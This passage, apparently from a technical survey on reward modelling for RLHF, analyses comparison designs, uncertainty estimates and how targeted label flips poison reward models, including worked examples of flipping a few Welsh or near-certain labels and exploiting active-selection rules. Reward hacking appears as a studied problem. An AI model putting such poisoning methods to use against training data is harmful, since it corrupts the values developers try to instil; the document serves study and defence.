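The tree in this experiment is a tree of text, not a tree-shaped comparison graph. A language model starts from the prompt, writes several openings, continues each in several ways, and so on. Each path from the root to a leaf is a complete response, and the annotator compares two randomly chosen leaves. Qiu and colleagues call the usual method, which generates each response independently, "chain-based", but it doesn't involve a chain of comparisons either.

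Their theory uses an induced Bayesian network, a graph whose nodes are all possible responses. Edges join responses that were compared in the data, and also responses whose rewards are related before any labelling because the pretrained model represents them similarly. The uncertainty about a reward gap is the variance that remains after combining the evidence along paths between the two responses. This resembles effective resistance, except that some of the edges come from the pretrained model. A typical path moves through a cluster of similar responses, crosses to another cluster through a human comparison, and continues to its target.

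The tree's advantage depends on how varied the responses are. Qiu and colleagues divide the space of responses into M clusters and suppose that the average uncertainty within a cluster shrinks as M^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. If the uncertainty along the prior-knowledge paths stays above a fixed level, the tree reduces the average uncertainty by a factor of order

(log n)^(1−α) / log log n,

where n is the number of comparisons. Their headline figure of log n / log log n is the limit as α approaches zero. If the uncertainty along those paths vanishes instead, independent responses do better. For less varied tasks, the two designs have the same rate.

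These factors are small at realistic sizes. With 20,000 comparisons and ignoring constants, the headline factor is 4.3, but it falls to 1.4 when α is 0.5. Independent responses do better once α exceeds about 0.64. The rates are upper bounds on the uncertainty, so comparing them doesn't prove which design is better on a particular dataset.

In the experiments, each reward model learned from about 20,000 comparisons per task, labelled by GPT-4. The models tuned with the tree-based reward won 65% of direct comparisons on average. GPT-4 also judged these, so the result partly measures how well each method reproduced GPT-4's preferences. The tree also reduced the amount of text to read, since its responses were 21% shorter on average than independent ones, not counting shared openings.

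The linear theory doesn't predict this gain. If two responses share some text and the model writes the rest of each independently, the expected design covariance is twice the average covariance of φ given the shared text. Sharing more text can only reduce that average, so with fixed features and evenly matched comparisons, the tree can't lower the expected resistance in any direction. This is another short derivation from the definitions. The gain must have come from something the calculation leaves out. GPT-4 may judge two continuations of the same text more reliably, or the network may learn better features from them. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

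### Comparing answers to different prompts

By the same calculation, it is better to compare responses that share nothing, including the prompt. The design covariance then includes differences between prompts as well as between responses to the same prompt. This can't raise the resistance of any contrast if the comparisons remain evenly matched. It also gives weight to features that depend only on the prompt.

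Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt pairs have larger reward gaps on average than same-prompt pairs when rewards follow a normal distribution within each prompt. They also prove that labels on cross-prompt pairs match the true order at least as often for a wider class of symmetric, single-peaked distributions. For example, if the average reward varies between prompts as much as rewards vary within a prompt, the share of correct labels can rise from 67% to 73%.

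Accurate labels aren't necessarily informative. For one feature with a weight of 1, a comparison with a reward gap of t contributes t²p(1−p) to the curvature, where p = σ(t). The contribution rises from 0.20 at a gap of 1 to a maximum of 0.44 at a gap of 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, then falls to 0.09 at a gap of 6. Cross-prompt pairs therefore help most when same-prompt gaps are small.

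Experiments by Sun and colleagues support this. They used six language models (three base models and a fine-tuned version of each), two datasets and 40,000 simulated labels per reward model, and judged each reward model by the quality of the response it picked out of 500. Cross-prompt labels gave better results than same-prompt labels. The advantage was largest when the same-prompt pairs consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten. Training on those pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model. When the pairs were the best and worst of the ten, cross-prompt comparisons made little difference. Randomly chosen same-prompt pairs had gaps in quality about as small as the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary datasets may have the same problem.

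However, the annotators in these experiments were existing reward models, which can score any two responses on one scale. People may find it much harder to say whether a poem is better than a program. If a reward model learned only from same-prompt comparisons, the arbitrary constant for each prompt also affects its cross-prompt labels. The results show that cross-prompt labels help when a common scale exists, but not that human annotators have one.

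### Optimal designs

So far, each design has followed a simple rule. Optimal design theory instead starts from a list of candidate comparisons and calculates how often to use each one. Let π(z) be the share of the budget that goes to a candidate z, so that the design covariance is Σ = Σ_z π(z) z zᵀ (the second Σ denotes a sum over candidates). Two criteria matter here:

- D-optimal designs maximise the determinant of Σ, which minimises the volume of the confidence region for the weights.
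- G-optimal designs minimise the largest value of zᵀΣ⁻¹z over all candidates, which makes the least certain candidate contrast as certain as possible.

By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, the same designs satisfy both criteria, and the smallest possible maximum is exactly d, the number of features. It can't be lower, because the average of zᵀΣ⁻¹z over the design's own comparisons is always d. With N comparisons, the best design therefore limits the leverage of every candidate to at most d/N, including candidates it never uses. Some optimal design uses at most d(d+1)/2 distinct comparisons.

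For listed items, d becomes n − 1, and comparing all pairs equally often reaches the cap. In a star, the resistance between two items other than the hub is twice the cap. In the earlier example with 96 comparisons on one feature and four on another, the best design uses 50 of each, which makes both resistances 0.02 instead of 0.01 and 0.25. Changing the features' units can change the smallest eigenvalue of Σ but not the optimal design, because it multiplies the determinant by the same factor for every design.

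*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) applies this theorem to reward models. Its algorithm starts with any distribution over the candidates and repeatedly moves weight to the candidate with the highest variance, until no variance exceeds the cap by more than a chosen margin. The algorithm needs no labels, so annotators can judge the whole selection at once. For each prompt, the shortfall is how far the reward of the fitted model's chosen response falls below the best available. The expected worst shortfall over all prompts is at most of order d/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on that rate in general.

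The guarantee is too weak to be useful for typical reward models. It requires at least d² comparisons, or about 17 million for 4,096 features. With Scheid and colleagues' constants, the bound exceeds the largest possible shortfall until there are more than 225d² comparisons, or about 3.8 billion.

An optimal design can't cover directions that are missing from the candidate list. Scheid and colleagues illustrate a related problem with prompts that arrive one at a time. The two responses to each prompt differ only in the first feature, except at the last prompt, where they differ only in the second. If the reward depends on the second feature, the learner has only one useful comparison, and the shortfall doesn't shrink as the number of earlier prompts grows. If the learner had seen the full list in advance, it could have requested repeated labels for the last pair.

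### Choosing comparisons as the labels arrive

The most informative comparisons also depend on how evenly matched the responses are, which nobody knows at the start. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that Scheid and colleagues leave the factor p(1−p) out of their criterion. If reward gaps never exceed 2, as Scheid and colleagues assume, p(1−p) lies between 0.105 and 0.25, so leaving it out multiplies the largest variance by at most 2.4. With larger gaps, the increase can be much greater.

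Liu and colleagues instead fit the reward, choose the comparison that most increases the determinant of the estimated curvature matrix, collect its label, and fit again. They also choose the annotator. Their model multiplies the reward gap by β, the annotator's reliability on that type of question. They prove that the most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative. For a reward gap of 3, an annotator with β = 0.8 gives about five times as much information about the weights as one with β = 2, because the second annotator's answer is almost certain in advance.

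They tested the method on simulated data with five features and on PRISM, a dataset with 42,306 comparisons derived from people's ratings of chatbot responses. On PRISM, they fitted reward models to 5,000 labels, using 3,072 fixed features from the language model Gemma-7b-it. The last two columns show the average human score of the responses these models picked, with labels collected in batches of 50 or 100.

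| What the method chooses | Average error in the weights, simulation | Human score, batches of 50 | Human score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 3.30 | 68.71 | 69.27 |
| Comparisons, ignoring p(1−p) | 1.84 | 68.76 | 68.73 |
| Comparisons, D-optimal | 1.48 | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Comparisons and annotators | 1.25 | 69.74 | 69.78 |

In the simulation, D-optimal choice of comparisons cut the error by more than half. On PRISM, it did slightly worse than random choice unless the method also chose the annotators. The method was also tested on nine sets of questions from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. With batches of 50, choosing only the comparisons beat random choice on four sets, and choosing the annotators as well beat it on all nine. With batches of 100, choosing only the comparisons beat random choice on none of the sets, and choosing both beat it on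 eight.

The ratio of labels to features may explain the difference. The simulation had 1,000 labels for five weights, while PRISM had 5,000 labels for 3,072 weights. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem implies that even random labels are almost certain to be separable at PRISM's ratio if the difference vectors are in general position, so the large-sample theory behind D-optimality doesn't apply.

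*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) reports much better results for D-optimality. The researchers compared eight selection rules on three language models and two datasets, with existing reward models as annotators. Each round started with 500 new prompts and ten responses to each, giving 22,500 possible same-prompt comparisons. Each rule chose 125 to 1,000 of these for labelling, and the researchers then retrained a small neural network on all the labels so far. They applied the D-optimal rule to the features in the network's last layer.

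Two versions of the D-optimal rule were best at ranking 500 responses per test prompt and at picking a good one. They were also more stable than the alternatives, which included choosing the most uncertain comparisons and choosing the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. Smaller batches improved the D-optimal results. Cross-prompt comparisons generally improved all eight rules, especially the one that chose the most uncertain comparisons.

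These results may be compatible with those on PRISM. Shen and colleagues select on features that the network has already adapted to the reward, and their simulated annotators all share the same values. Real annotators' values differ, and the clearest gains on PRISM came from choosing among annotators.

In a two-dimensional illustration by Shen and colleagues, the D-optimal rule often compared many points with a single one. A design optimised for precision can therefore contain small stars, with different anchors in different parts of the feature space.

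### Do even leverages protect against chosen flips?

Spreading leverage evenly removes the worst targets for an attacker. With 50 comparisons on each feature, one flip moves either weight by 0.08, but with 96 on the first feature and four on the second, one flip could move the second weight by 1.10. In general, if the comparisons are evenly matched, the influence formula and the cap d/N imply that one flip moves any candidate contrast by at most 4d/N, to first order.

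That limit still allows damage when there are many features. For 4,096 features and 160,000 comparisons, it is about 0.10 in log-odds per flip, so seven flips might turn even odds into two to one. This can happen if the design consists of 4,096 perpendicular comparisons, each repeated about 39 times.

Two designs can have identical leverages but differ greatly in how much corruption they tolerate. Suppose there are eight features, and the two responses in every candidate comparison differ by +1 or −1 in each. Ignoring the order of the responses, there are 128 such difference vectors. We could use all 128 ten times each, or pick eight that are mutually perpendicular and use each 160 times. Both designs are D-optimal, and every comparison has a leverage of 8/1,280. By the hyperplane count, an attacker has to corrupt 320 comparisons to make the weights unidentifiable in the first design, but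 only 80 in the second. The two designs have the same covariance, so any criterion based on it alone rates them equally. This example is derived from the definitions, and it suggests that a designer worried about corruption should choose the optimal design with the largest number of distinct comparisons.

The usual selection rules also conflict with some defences. Adding a comparison z multiplies the determinant of the curvature matrix H by 1 + p(1−p)zᵀH⁻¹z, so the rule of Liu and colleagues picks the comparison that would have the most leverage. Shen and colleagues use an approximation that in effect ranks candidates by their leverage in the whole pool. Trim-K and the algorithm for contextual dueling bandits tend to discard high-leverage comparisons or give them less weight. Someone who can add prompts or responses to the pool could exploit the selection rule by submitting pairs with extreme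 features, which are likely to be selected. If that person also labels the pairs, the design directs the labelling budget to the false comparisons that do the most damage.

None of these experiments on reward models includes an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. Sun and colleagues vary the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%, but the errors are random. Liu and colleagues find that their method remains stable when they add random errors to the annotators' estimated reliabilities, but this tests the effect of misjudging annotators, not of dishonest annotators.

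## Which prompt–response regions are poorly constrained and easy to shift?

Auditors usually can't choose the comparisons in a preference dataset, because it already exists, so they have to look for the weak regions it leaves. For any contrast, they need the standard error of the reward difference and how far one label flip can move that difference. The two often rise together, but in some regions the standard error is infinite and no flip has any effect.

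### Features that never differ within a pair

When annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels from z, so the overall level of reward on each prompt is arbitrary. This does no harm when a developer ranks answers to one prompt, since every answer's reward shifts by the same amount. Nor does it harm the usual form of reinforcement learning, which maximises the reward minus β times the divergence from the original model π_ref. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y | x)e^(r(x, y)/β). Adding an amount that depends only on x to the reward multiplies this expression by the same factor for every response, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

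Comparing rewards across prompts is riskier. Suppose two answers to one prompt have rewards of 3 and 1, and two answers to another have rewards of 1 and −1. A developer who keeps only answers with rewards above 2 keeps one answer, from the first prompt. Adding 4 to both rewards on the second prompt changes no preference probability, but the developer then keeps three answers.

Some features never differ within a compared pair even though a language model can vary them. Suppose both responses to a Welsh prompt are always in Welsh, and both responses to an English prompt are always in English. The language feature then cancels from every comparison, as a prompt feature does. If a language model later answers a Welsh prompt in English, the data don't determine how that answer's reward compares with a Welsh one's. Flipping labels can't shift this contrast, because it lies outside the span of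 the difference vectors, but adding a few comparisons between Welsh and English answers can.

Arbitrary reward levels also distort estimates of uncertainty. In the earlier example from Zhu and colleagues, one prompt has two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the data constrain only the second weight. With 100 evenly split comparisons and a penalty of λ = 1, the gap between the rewards has a standard deviation of 0.20, while the rewards themselves have standard deviations of 1.02 and 1. Almost all of the uncertainty in each reward comes from the first weight, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

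Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector φ₀ from every feature vector before measuring uncertainty. This doesn't change which policy has the highest reward. With φ₀ = (1, 0), the first response's standard deviation falls from 1.02 to 0.20. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. If prompts have features of their own, a short derivation supports using the average feature vector of the original model's responses over all prompts. The prompts are the same for every policy, so subtracting this average cancels the average prompt features.

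### Features that seldom differ

Most weak directions have some data. In the earlier citation example, 1% of responses had the feature, and about 2% of random pairs differed in it. About 2% of pairs also differ when 99% of responses have a feature, so the data can constrain the weight on a nearly universal format as poorly as the weight on a very rare one.

Rewards for rare topics and languages are poorly constrained and easy to shift when the reward model can treat them separately. Suppose annotators compare a formal response with an informal one 9,900 times in English and 100 times in Welsh, and prefer each response half the time in both languages. One feature marks formal responses and another marks formal responses in Welsh, so z is (1, 0) for English comparisons and (1, 1) for Welsh ones.

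Reversing ten Welsh labels, or 0.1% of the data, changes the Welsh record to 60–40 and moves the reward for formality in Welsh by 0.41, while reversing ten English labels moves the English reward by only 0.004. The Welsh flips don't affect the English reward, so no test in English can reveal them. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a similar attack, which finds the comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels.

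Without the second feature, both languages share one weight, and ten flips in either language move it by 0.004. But the reward model then can't represent a real difference between Welsh and English readers. A penalty of λ = 25 is a compromise that roughly halves both the shift from the ten Welsh flips and any real difference the model learns between the languages.

Comparisons between near-identical responses also constrain the reward weakly. Each comparison adds p(1−p)z zᵀ to the curvature matrix H, a term that scales with the square of the length of z, while flipping its label changes the gradient by z. If two responses differ by a tenth as much as usual, their comparison adds a hundredth of the usual curvature, and flipping its label has a tenth of the usual effect on the gradient. For example, 100 comparisons of evenly matched responses that differ by one unit in a feature give its weight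 a curvature of 25. Adding 100 comparisons of evenly matched responses that differ by 0.1 raises this only to 25.25. Flipping one of the added labels then moves the weight by about 0.004, compared with about 0.04 for one of the original labels.

Flipped labels on near-identical pairs are dangerous if no other comparisons cover the direction in which those pairs differ. With only the 100 near-identical pairs, the curvature is 0.25, the standard error of the weight is 2, and one flip moves the weight by 0.4. That flip changes the reward gap between the compared responses by 0.04, but it changes the gap between two responses that differ by a full unit by 0.4. Trim-K, Yang and colleagues' defence, removes the comparisons with the longest difference vectors, so it tends to keep near-identical pairs.

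### Comparisons with a nearly certain outcome

A comparison with a long difference vector z gives little information if its outcome is almost certain, because p(1−p) is close to zero. Flipping the comparison's label still changes the gradient by z, and Yang and colleagues showed that this change doesn't depend on the current weights. The table shows the effect for 100 comparisons with the same difference vector.

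| Record | Fitted gap | Standard error | Shift from reversing one win | Flips needed for an even record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 90–10 | 2.20 | 0.33 | −0.11 | 40 |
| 99–1 | 4.60 | 1.01 | −0.70 | 49 |

In each row, reversing one win lowers the leading response's fitted chance of winning by only one percentage point. When the record is 99–1, one reversal therefore doesn't change which response ranks higher, but it can substantially change the gap between their fitted scores.

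The larger danger is to other contrasts that use the same weights. Suppose 10,000 comparisons between correct and wrong answers of equal length give correctness a weight of 4.2. In 100 more comparisons, the correct answer is also longer, and it wins 99 times. The fitted reward gap in those 100 comparisons is 4.6, so length gets a weight of 0.4. Reversing one of the 99 wins lowers the gap to 3.9 and the length weight to −0.3, so changing one label in 10,100 makes the reward model prefer shorter answers. But the standard error of the length weight was about 1, so its sign was already uncertain before the change.

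Near-certain comparisons also weaken formal guarantees. Yang and colleagues prove a bound for Trim-K that is inversely proportional to the smallest value of p(1−p) that any remaining comparison can take during training. If p can reach 99%, the bound is about 25 times looser than if every comparison stayed evenly matched.

### Responses that appear only after optimisation

Training a language model to maximise a fitted reward tends to move it towards poorly constrained regions. In the earlier example with 96 comparisons on one feature and four on another, the standard errors of the weights were 0.20 and 1.00. If annotators care about neither feature, the fitted reward is entirely error, and a policy that maximises it moves in the direction of that error. By the large-sample formula, 96% of the expected squared error in the weights comes from the second feature, which had only four comparisons.

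*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) argues that preference data probably fail to cover the responses that matter after optimisation. It cites an earlier experiment in which the average ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion. It also reports a measured average divergence of 456 between Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, two models from the same family.

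These figures make poor coverage plausible but don't prove it. Over 250 words, a ratio of e²⁵ requires each word to be only about 10% more likely on average. A response that the original model would almost never write word for word can still have ordinary features, and a linear reward model depends only on features. The probability ratio is only an upper limit on the coverage coefficient that Ye and colleagues use, so coverage can still be good when the ratio is large.

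Zhu and colleagues prove that poor coverage can produce a bad policy no matter how much data is collected. Their example has one prompt, four possible responses and true weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and they determine the second weight. Only the remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3, gives information about the first weight. Response 3 is better than response 2, but response 2 wins with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. If response 2 wins, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit on the weights allows. With plenty of data on the second weight, the policy then picks response 1, which is worse than response 4 by 1.0.

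More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 don't help. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall is at least 0.1 for every n, and for large n it is about 0.27. In the 73% of cases where response 3 wins its one comparison, an attacker can make the policy pick response 1 by flipping that label.

Their remedy is a pessimistic estimator. It considers all weights within a confidence region around the maximum likelihood estimate, finds the lowest expected reward that each policy could have, and picks the policy whose lowest reward is highest. Apart from the limit on the weights, this is equivalent to maximising

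a·θ̂ − f √(aᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹a),

where a is the policy's average feature vector minus the reference vector φ₀. The factor f is the error bound from their lemma, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n for a suitable λ.

With φ₀ = 0 and negligible λ, the square root in the example is about 1 for response 4 and about √n for responses 1 and 2. (The printed proof gives n/(n−1) for response 4, but direct calculation gives √(n/(n−1)).) As n grows, the penalty on response 4 goes to zero while the penalty on response 1 doesn't shrink, so a single lucky or falsified label is no longer enough to make response 1 win.

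The guarantee requires the data to cover the best policy but not every other policy. The shortfall is at most a constant times f times the square root above, calculated for the best policy. If the data cover that policy poorly, the same bound applies to the shortfall relative to any other policy they cover well. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, when this square root is bounded, no method can improve on the rate by more than a constant factor.

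Pessimism protects against overrated responses in poorly constrained regions, but it also rejects good ones there. If we set the universal constant in the lemma to 1 and require 95% confidence, the estimator needs about 50 million comparisons before it ranks response 4 above response 3. Until then it picks response 3, which has no penalty because its features equal φ₀, for a shortfall of 0.1. If the true weights were (1, 0.1, −1.1) instead, response 1 would be the best, and the estimator would still not choose it, for a shortfall of at least 1.

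Practical versions replace the confidence region with a simpler estimate of uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) scores N candidate responses, subtracts a multiple of each score's estimated uncertainty, and picks the response with the highest result.

### Uncertainty on real reward models

The most direct way to apply this theory to a real reward model is to treat its last layer as the linear model and its other layers as fixed features. The last layer's weights are then approximately normal with covariance H⁻¹. As *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out, this ignores uncertainty about the features.

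*RewardUQ* (2026) compares this last-layer method with three alternatives: an ensemble of small networks on top of fixed features, an ensemble that also adapts the inner layers, and repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off. The tests used base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three training sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. The last-layer method scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better on one training set. Both methods did much better with features from a model already trained to predict rewards. Scores improved less and less as model size increased, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in the larger models.

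The methods' confidence bounds also had calibration errors below 0.01, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because bounds from 0 to 1 would score perfectly. The measure penalises a lower bound on a preference probability only when it is above the observed frequency. The procedure tends to make the bounds wide because it adds the uncertainties of the two rewards. In the example with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), adding them gives 2.02, while the standard deviation of the reward gap is 0.20. To save computation, the last-layer version leaves p(1−p) out of H, so it can't detect the weakness caused by near-certain comparisons.

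In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) avoid arbitrary reward levels by training a model on 6,766 comparisons to read both responses together and predict the preference directly. They calculated the model's uncertainty from features of the pair, using a matrix of the same form as H. This uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. It was consistently higher on the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench than on the dataset used for training, and the model was less accurate when its uncertainty was higher.

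They then sent the most uncertain pairs to a stronger but slower judge, the language model DeepSeek-R1, and compared the results with those from sending the same number of random pairs.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
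| RM-Bench | none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Uncertainty therefore helps to find errors. Part of the advantage may come from finding subjects where the reward model is weak, rather than individual mistakes. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy by 24 percentage points in both mathematics and coding but only 6 in chat. The judge's lead over the reward model was also much larger in those two subjects than in chat.

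Disagreement within an ensemble can miss poorly covered directions. Linear reward models trained to convergence on the same data agree in every direction where the data determine a unique weight, even if only four comparisons cover it. The members differ only because of different starting points, a penalty tied to those starting points, or different samples of the data. *RewardUQ* uses such a penalty, plus another that centres rewards around zero so that arbitrary reward levels don't look like disagreement. False labels that every member trains on can mislead all of them in the same way, so agreement is not evidence that the labels are honest.

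*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that several ways of combining an ensemble are special cases or approximations of one pessimistic formula. For a normally distributed reward with mean μ and variance σ², the formula reduces to μ − σ²/(2β), where β is again the weight on divergence from the original model. The paper stresses that the penalty is useful only if σ² tracks the model's real uncertainty. With five ensemble members, the estimate of σ² has a relative error of about 71%.

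*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) instead learns a distribution of rewards for each response from ordinary comparisons. It was better than existing methods at identifying both inconsistent labels and responses unlike the training data. Penalising uncertain rewards during reinforcement learning allowed the language model to train for longer before its test performance declined.

### Does high uncertainty mean easy poisoning?

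These studies of reward models link uncertainty to errors, unfamiliar data and reward hacking. They don't test whether an attacker needs fewer flips where uncertainty is high. The examples in this section suggest that uncertainty doesn't reliably predict how many flips an attacker needs.

| Contrast | Standard error | Shift from one flip |
|---|---|---|
| Formality in English, 9,900 comparisons | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
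| Formality in Welsh, 100 comparisons | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Gap with a 99–1 record | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| Feature covered only by near-identical pairs | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Welsh answer against English answer, never compared | unlimited | 0 |

By the earlier bound, K flips among evenly matched comparisons can shift an estimate by at most 2√K standard errors. A low standard error therefore limits the damage, but a high one doesn't imply that flips are effective.

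The same caution applies to the chance that a judgment has the wrong sign. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates this chance from the last-layer distribution for a response's advantage, which is its reward relative to other responses to the same prompt. An advantage of 0.4 has a 2% chance of having the wrong sign if its standard deviation is 0.2, and a 34% chance if it is 1. But in the earlier comparison of chains, a flip moved one gap ten times as far as another with the same standard error.

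The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) links vulnerability to scarce data. It proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to make an accurate prediction, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. Suppose ten relevant comparisons are enough to settle a preference, and the training set has 10,000 comparisons. If every comparison is relevant, n is 10 and the limit is on the order of 1,000 poisoned comparisons. If only one in a hundred is relevant, n is about 1,000 and the limit is on the order of 10.

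In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea directly on image classifiers. They measured each test image's stability, meaning how often a clean model classified it correctly over many training runs, including the early stages. They then altered 1% of the training images imperceptibly to make the model misclassify a chosen test image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack succeeded in 94% of attempts on the least stable aeroplane images and 47% on the most stable.

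The relationship was weaker outside these extremes. For 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, the correlation between stability and attack success was −0.14 for one attack and −0.51 for another. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, stability didn't consistently predict attack success, and in one test the least stable images were the hardest to poison. The researchers suggest that the model had too few images per class to learn the classes well.

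In one CIFAR-10 test, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on images that were more stable during training and 91% of the time on less stable ones. The clean model's final confidence averaged at least 99.8% on both groups, so it was no substitute for measuring stability during training. These attacks altered images and left the labels correct, so the results don't show how well either measure would predict the effect of flipped preference labels.

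*RewardUQ* warns that good uncertainty estimates could give attackers an additional attack vector. For a linear reward model, though, neither attackers nor defenders have to rely on these estimates, because the influence formula directly estimates how each flip affects a chosen contrast.

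## Does the picture hold when a neural network learns its own features?

The influence formula assumes that φ stays fixed, but when developers fine-tune the whole language model, the labels affect the features as well as the weights on them. The difference vector z of a comparison then changes during training, and so does everything computed from it, including the design covariance, the leverages and the resistances.

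### What changes when the features change

For example, a reward model might have a single learned feature, φ = v₁ × (citations) + v₂ × (length), and a reward of wφ, with current values w = 1, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.1. In one comparison, both responses have the same number of citations, and the winner is one unit longer. An attacker flips that label, and the developer takes one small gradient step of size η. The table shows how much of the resulting change comes from the flip.

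| What the step trains | Reward for one more citation | Reward for one more unit of length |
|---|---|---|
| w only | −0.10η | −0.01η |
| w, v₁ and v₂ | −0.10η | −1.01η |

When only w can change, the flip affects citations ten times as much as length, because w scales both together. When the feature can change too, the flip mostly affects length. Auditing only the last layer would miss about 99% of the effect on length.

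The shift that a flip causes in the gradient also now depends on the model's parameters. Yang and colleagues show that for a neural reward model, the shift is the gradient of the winner's reward minus the gradient of the loser's, both at the current parameters. In the example, the shift for (w, v₁, v₂) is (0.1, 0, 1) now and would be (1, 0, 1) if v₂ grew to 1.

An attacker can still look for flips that make the total gradient zero at chosen parameters. But the loss is no longer convex, so training may end somewhere else, and a small remaining gradient doesn't guarantee that training ends near those parameters. The lower bounds on the number of flips are also much less useful, because they can rule out one set of parameters as an end point while many other sets can produce nearly the same rewards.

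False labels can also change the design covariance. In the last layer, the length comparison has z = 0.1 and adds 0.01 to NΣ. If enough labels favour length to raise v₂ to 1, the same comparison adds 1. An auditor who computes leverages from a poisoned model therefore uses features that the false labels helped shape.

If training only applies an invertible linear map to the features φ, the unregularised resistances stay the same. The results change when the network starts or stops distinguishing certain responses. This also affects which cycles are visible, as Dong and colleagues found with finer representations.

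The starting point also matters, because a reward model usually begins as a language model that already represents length and flattery. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, argue that reward training can amplify such signals even when they are irrelevant to what people value.

### Freezing the features or linearising the network

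The last-layer method, the simpler of the two usual approximations, freezes the trained features. It is exact if the developer trains only a linear layer on stored embeddings. For a fine-tuned network, it is reasonable when the features would have been nearly the same without the labels in question, for example because thousands of other comparisons also depend on length. It is poor when a few labels are the main reason the network represents something at all.

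Linearisation keeps all the parameters but assumes that the reward changes linearly with them near their trained values θ̂:

r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ̂(x, y) + (θ − θ̂)·∇r_θ̂(x, y).

The gradient ∇r replaces φ, and z becomes the difference between two gradients. The formulas for influence and leverage then apply and reproduce the second row of the table above. Linearisation is reasonable when the altered labels would move the parameters only slightly, as in a short extra round of training from θ̂. It is less reliable for retraining from scratch, which may end at distant parameters with different gradients.

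The influence formula also needs an invertible H and a gradient of zero at θ̂. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that the loss surfaces of neural networks are often singular or negatively curved, and that developers rarely train the networks to convergence. Adding a penalty term λI to H makes it invertible, but the computed influence then depends on λ.

That dependence can be strong because linearisation produces so many features. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model with low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each comparison's gradient still had 42 million entries, and there were only 15,000 comparisons. Without regularisation, data with so few comparisons per feature are typically separable and every comparison has a leverage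 of 1. The penalty or the stopping point therefore largely determines how far a label can move the reward.

High dimension also causes errors when the features are frozen. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, fitted logistic regressions to fixed embeddings of images, text and sound, then removed 0.1% to 5% of the training examples and refitted. The influence formula typically underestimated the effect of the removal. Dividing each example's influence by 1 − h, where h is its leverage, made the predictions much more accurate on every dataset.

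In the example with 96 comparisons on one feature and four on another, each of the four has a leverage of 0.25. Removing one win from their 2–2 record moves the second feature's weight by 0.69. The influence formula predicts a change of 0.50. Dividing that by 0.75, which is one minus the leverage, accounts for the curvature lost with the removed comparison and gives 0.67.

A flip removes no curvature, so the formula for flips doesn't need this correction. The correction has limits even for removals, since removing both wins makes the second weight infinite, but the corrected influences add up to only 1.33. Rubinstein and Hopkins's guarantee for groups requires different examples to overlap little after adjusting for H, but repeated comparisons of the same pair overlap completely.

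In the HH-RLHF example with 4,096 fixed features, the average leverage is low, so the correction matters mainly for unusual comparisons. Rubinstein and Hopkins added mislabelled images to a training set and predicted the effect of removing each one. The uncorrected formula tended to underestimate this effect, so an auditor who relied on it could overlook a harmful example.

### Convergence on a fixed embedding

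A neural network on top of a fixed embedding is more flexible than a linear layer but still doesn't learn the embedding. Sun and colleagues prove that the preference probabilities from such a network converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons, n, grows. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The embedding is known and has d entries between 0 and 1, and the true reward is a smooth function of it.
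- Near-certain outcomes are sufficiently rare among the compared pairs.
- The network uses a standard activation function (ReLU), and its weights are at most 1 in size and mostly zero.
- Training gets close to the lowest loss that any such network could reach.

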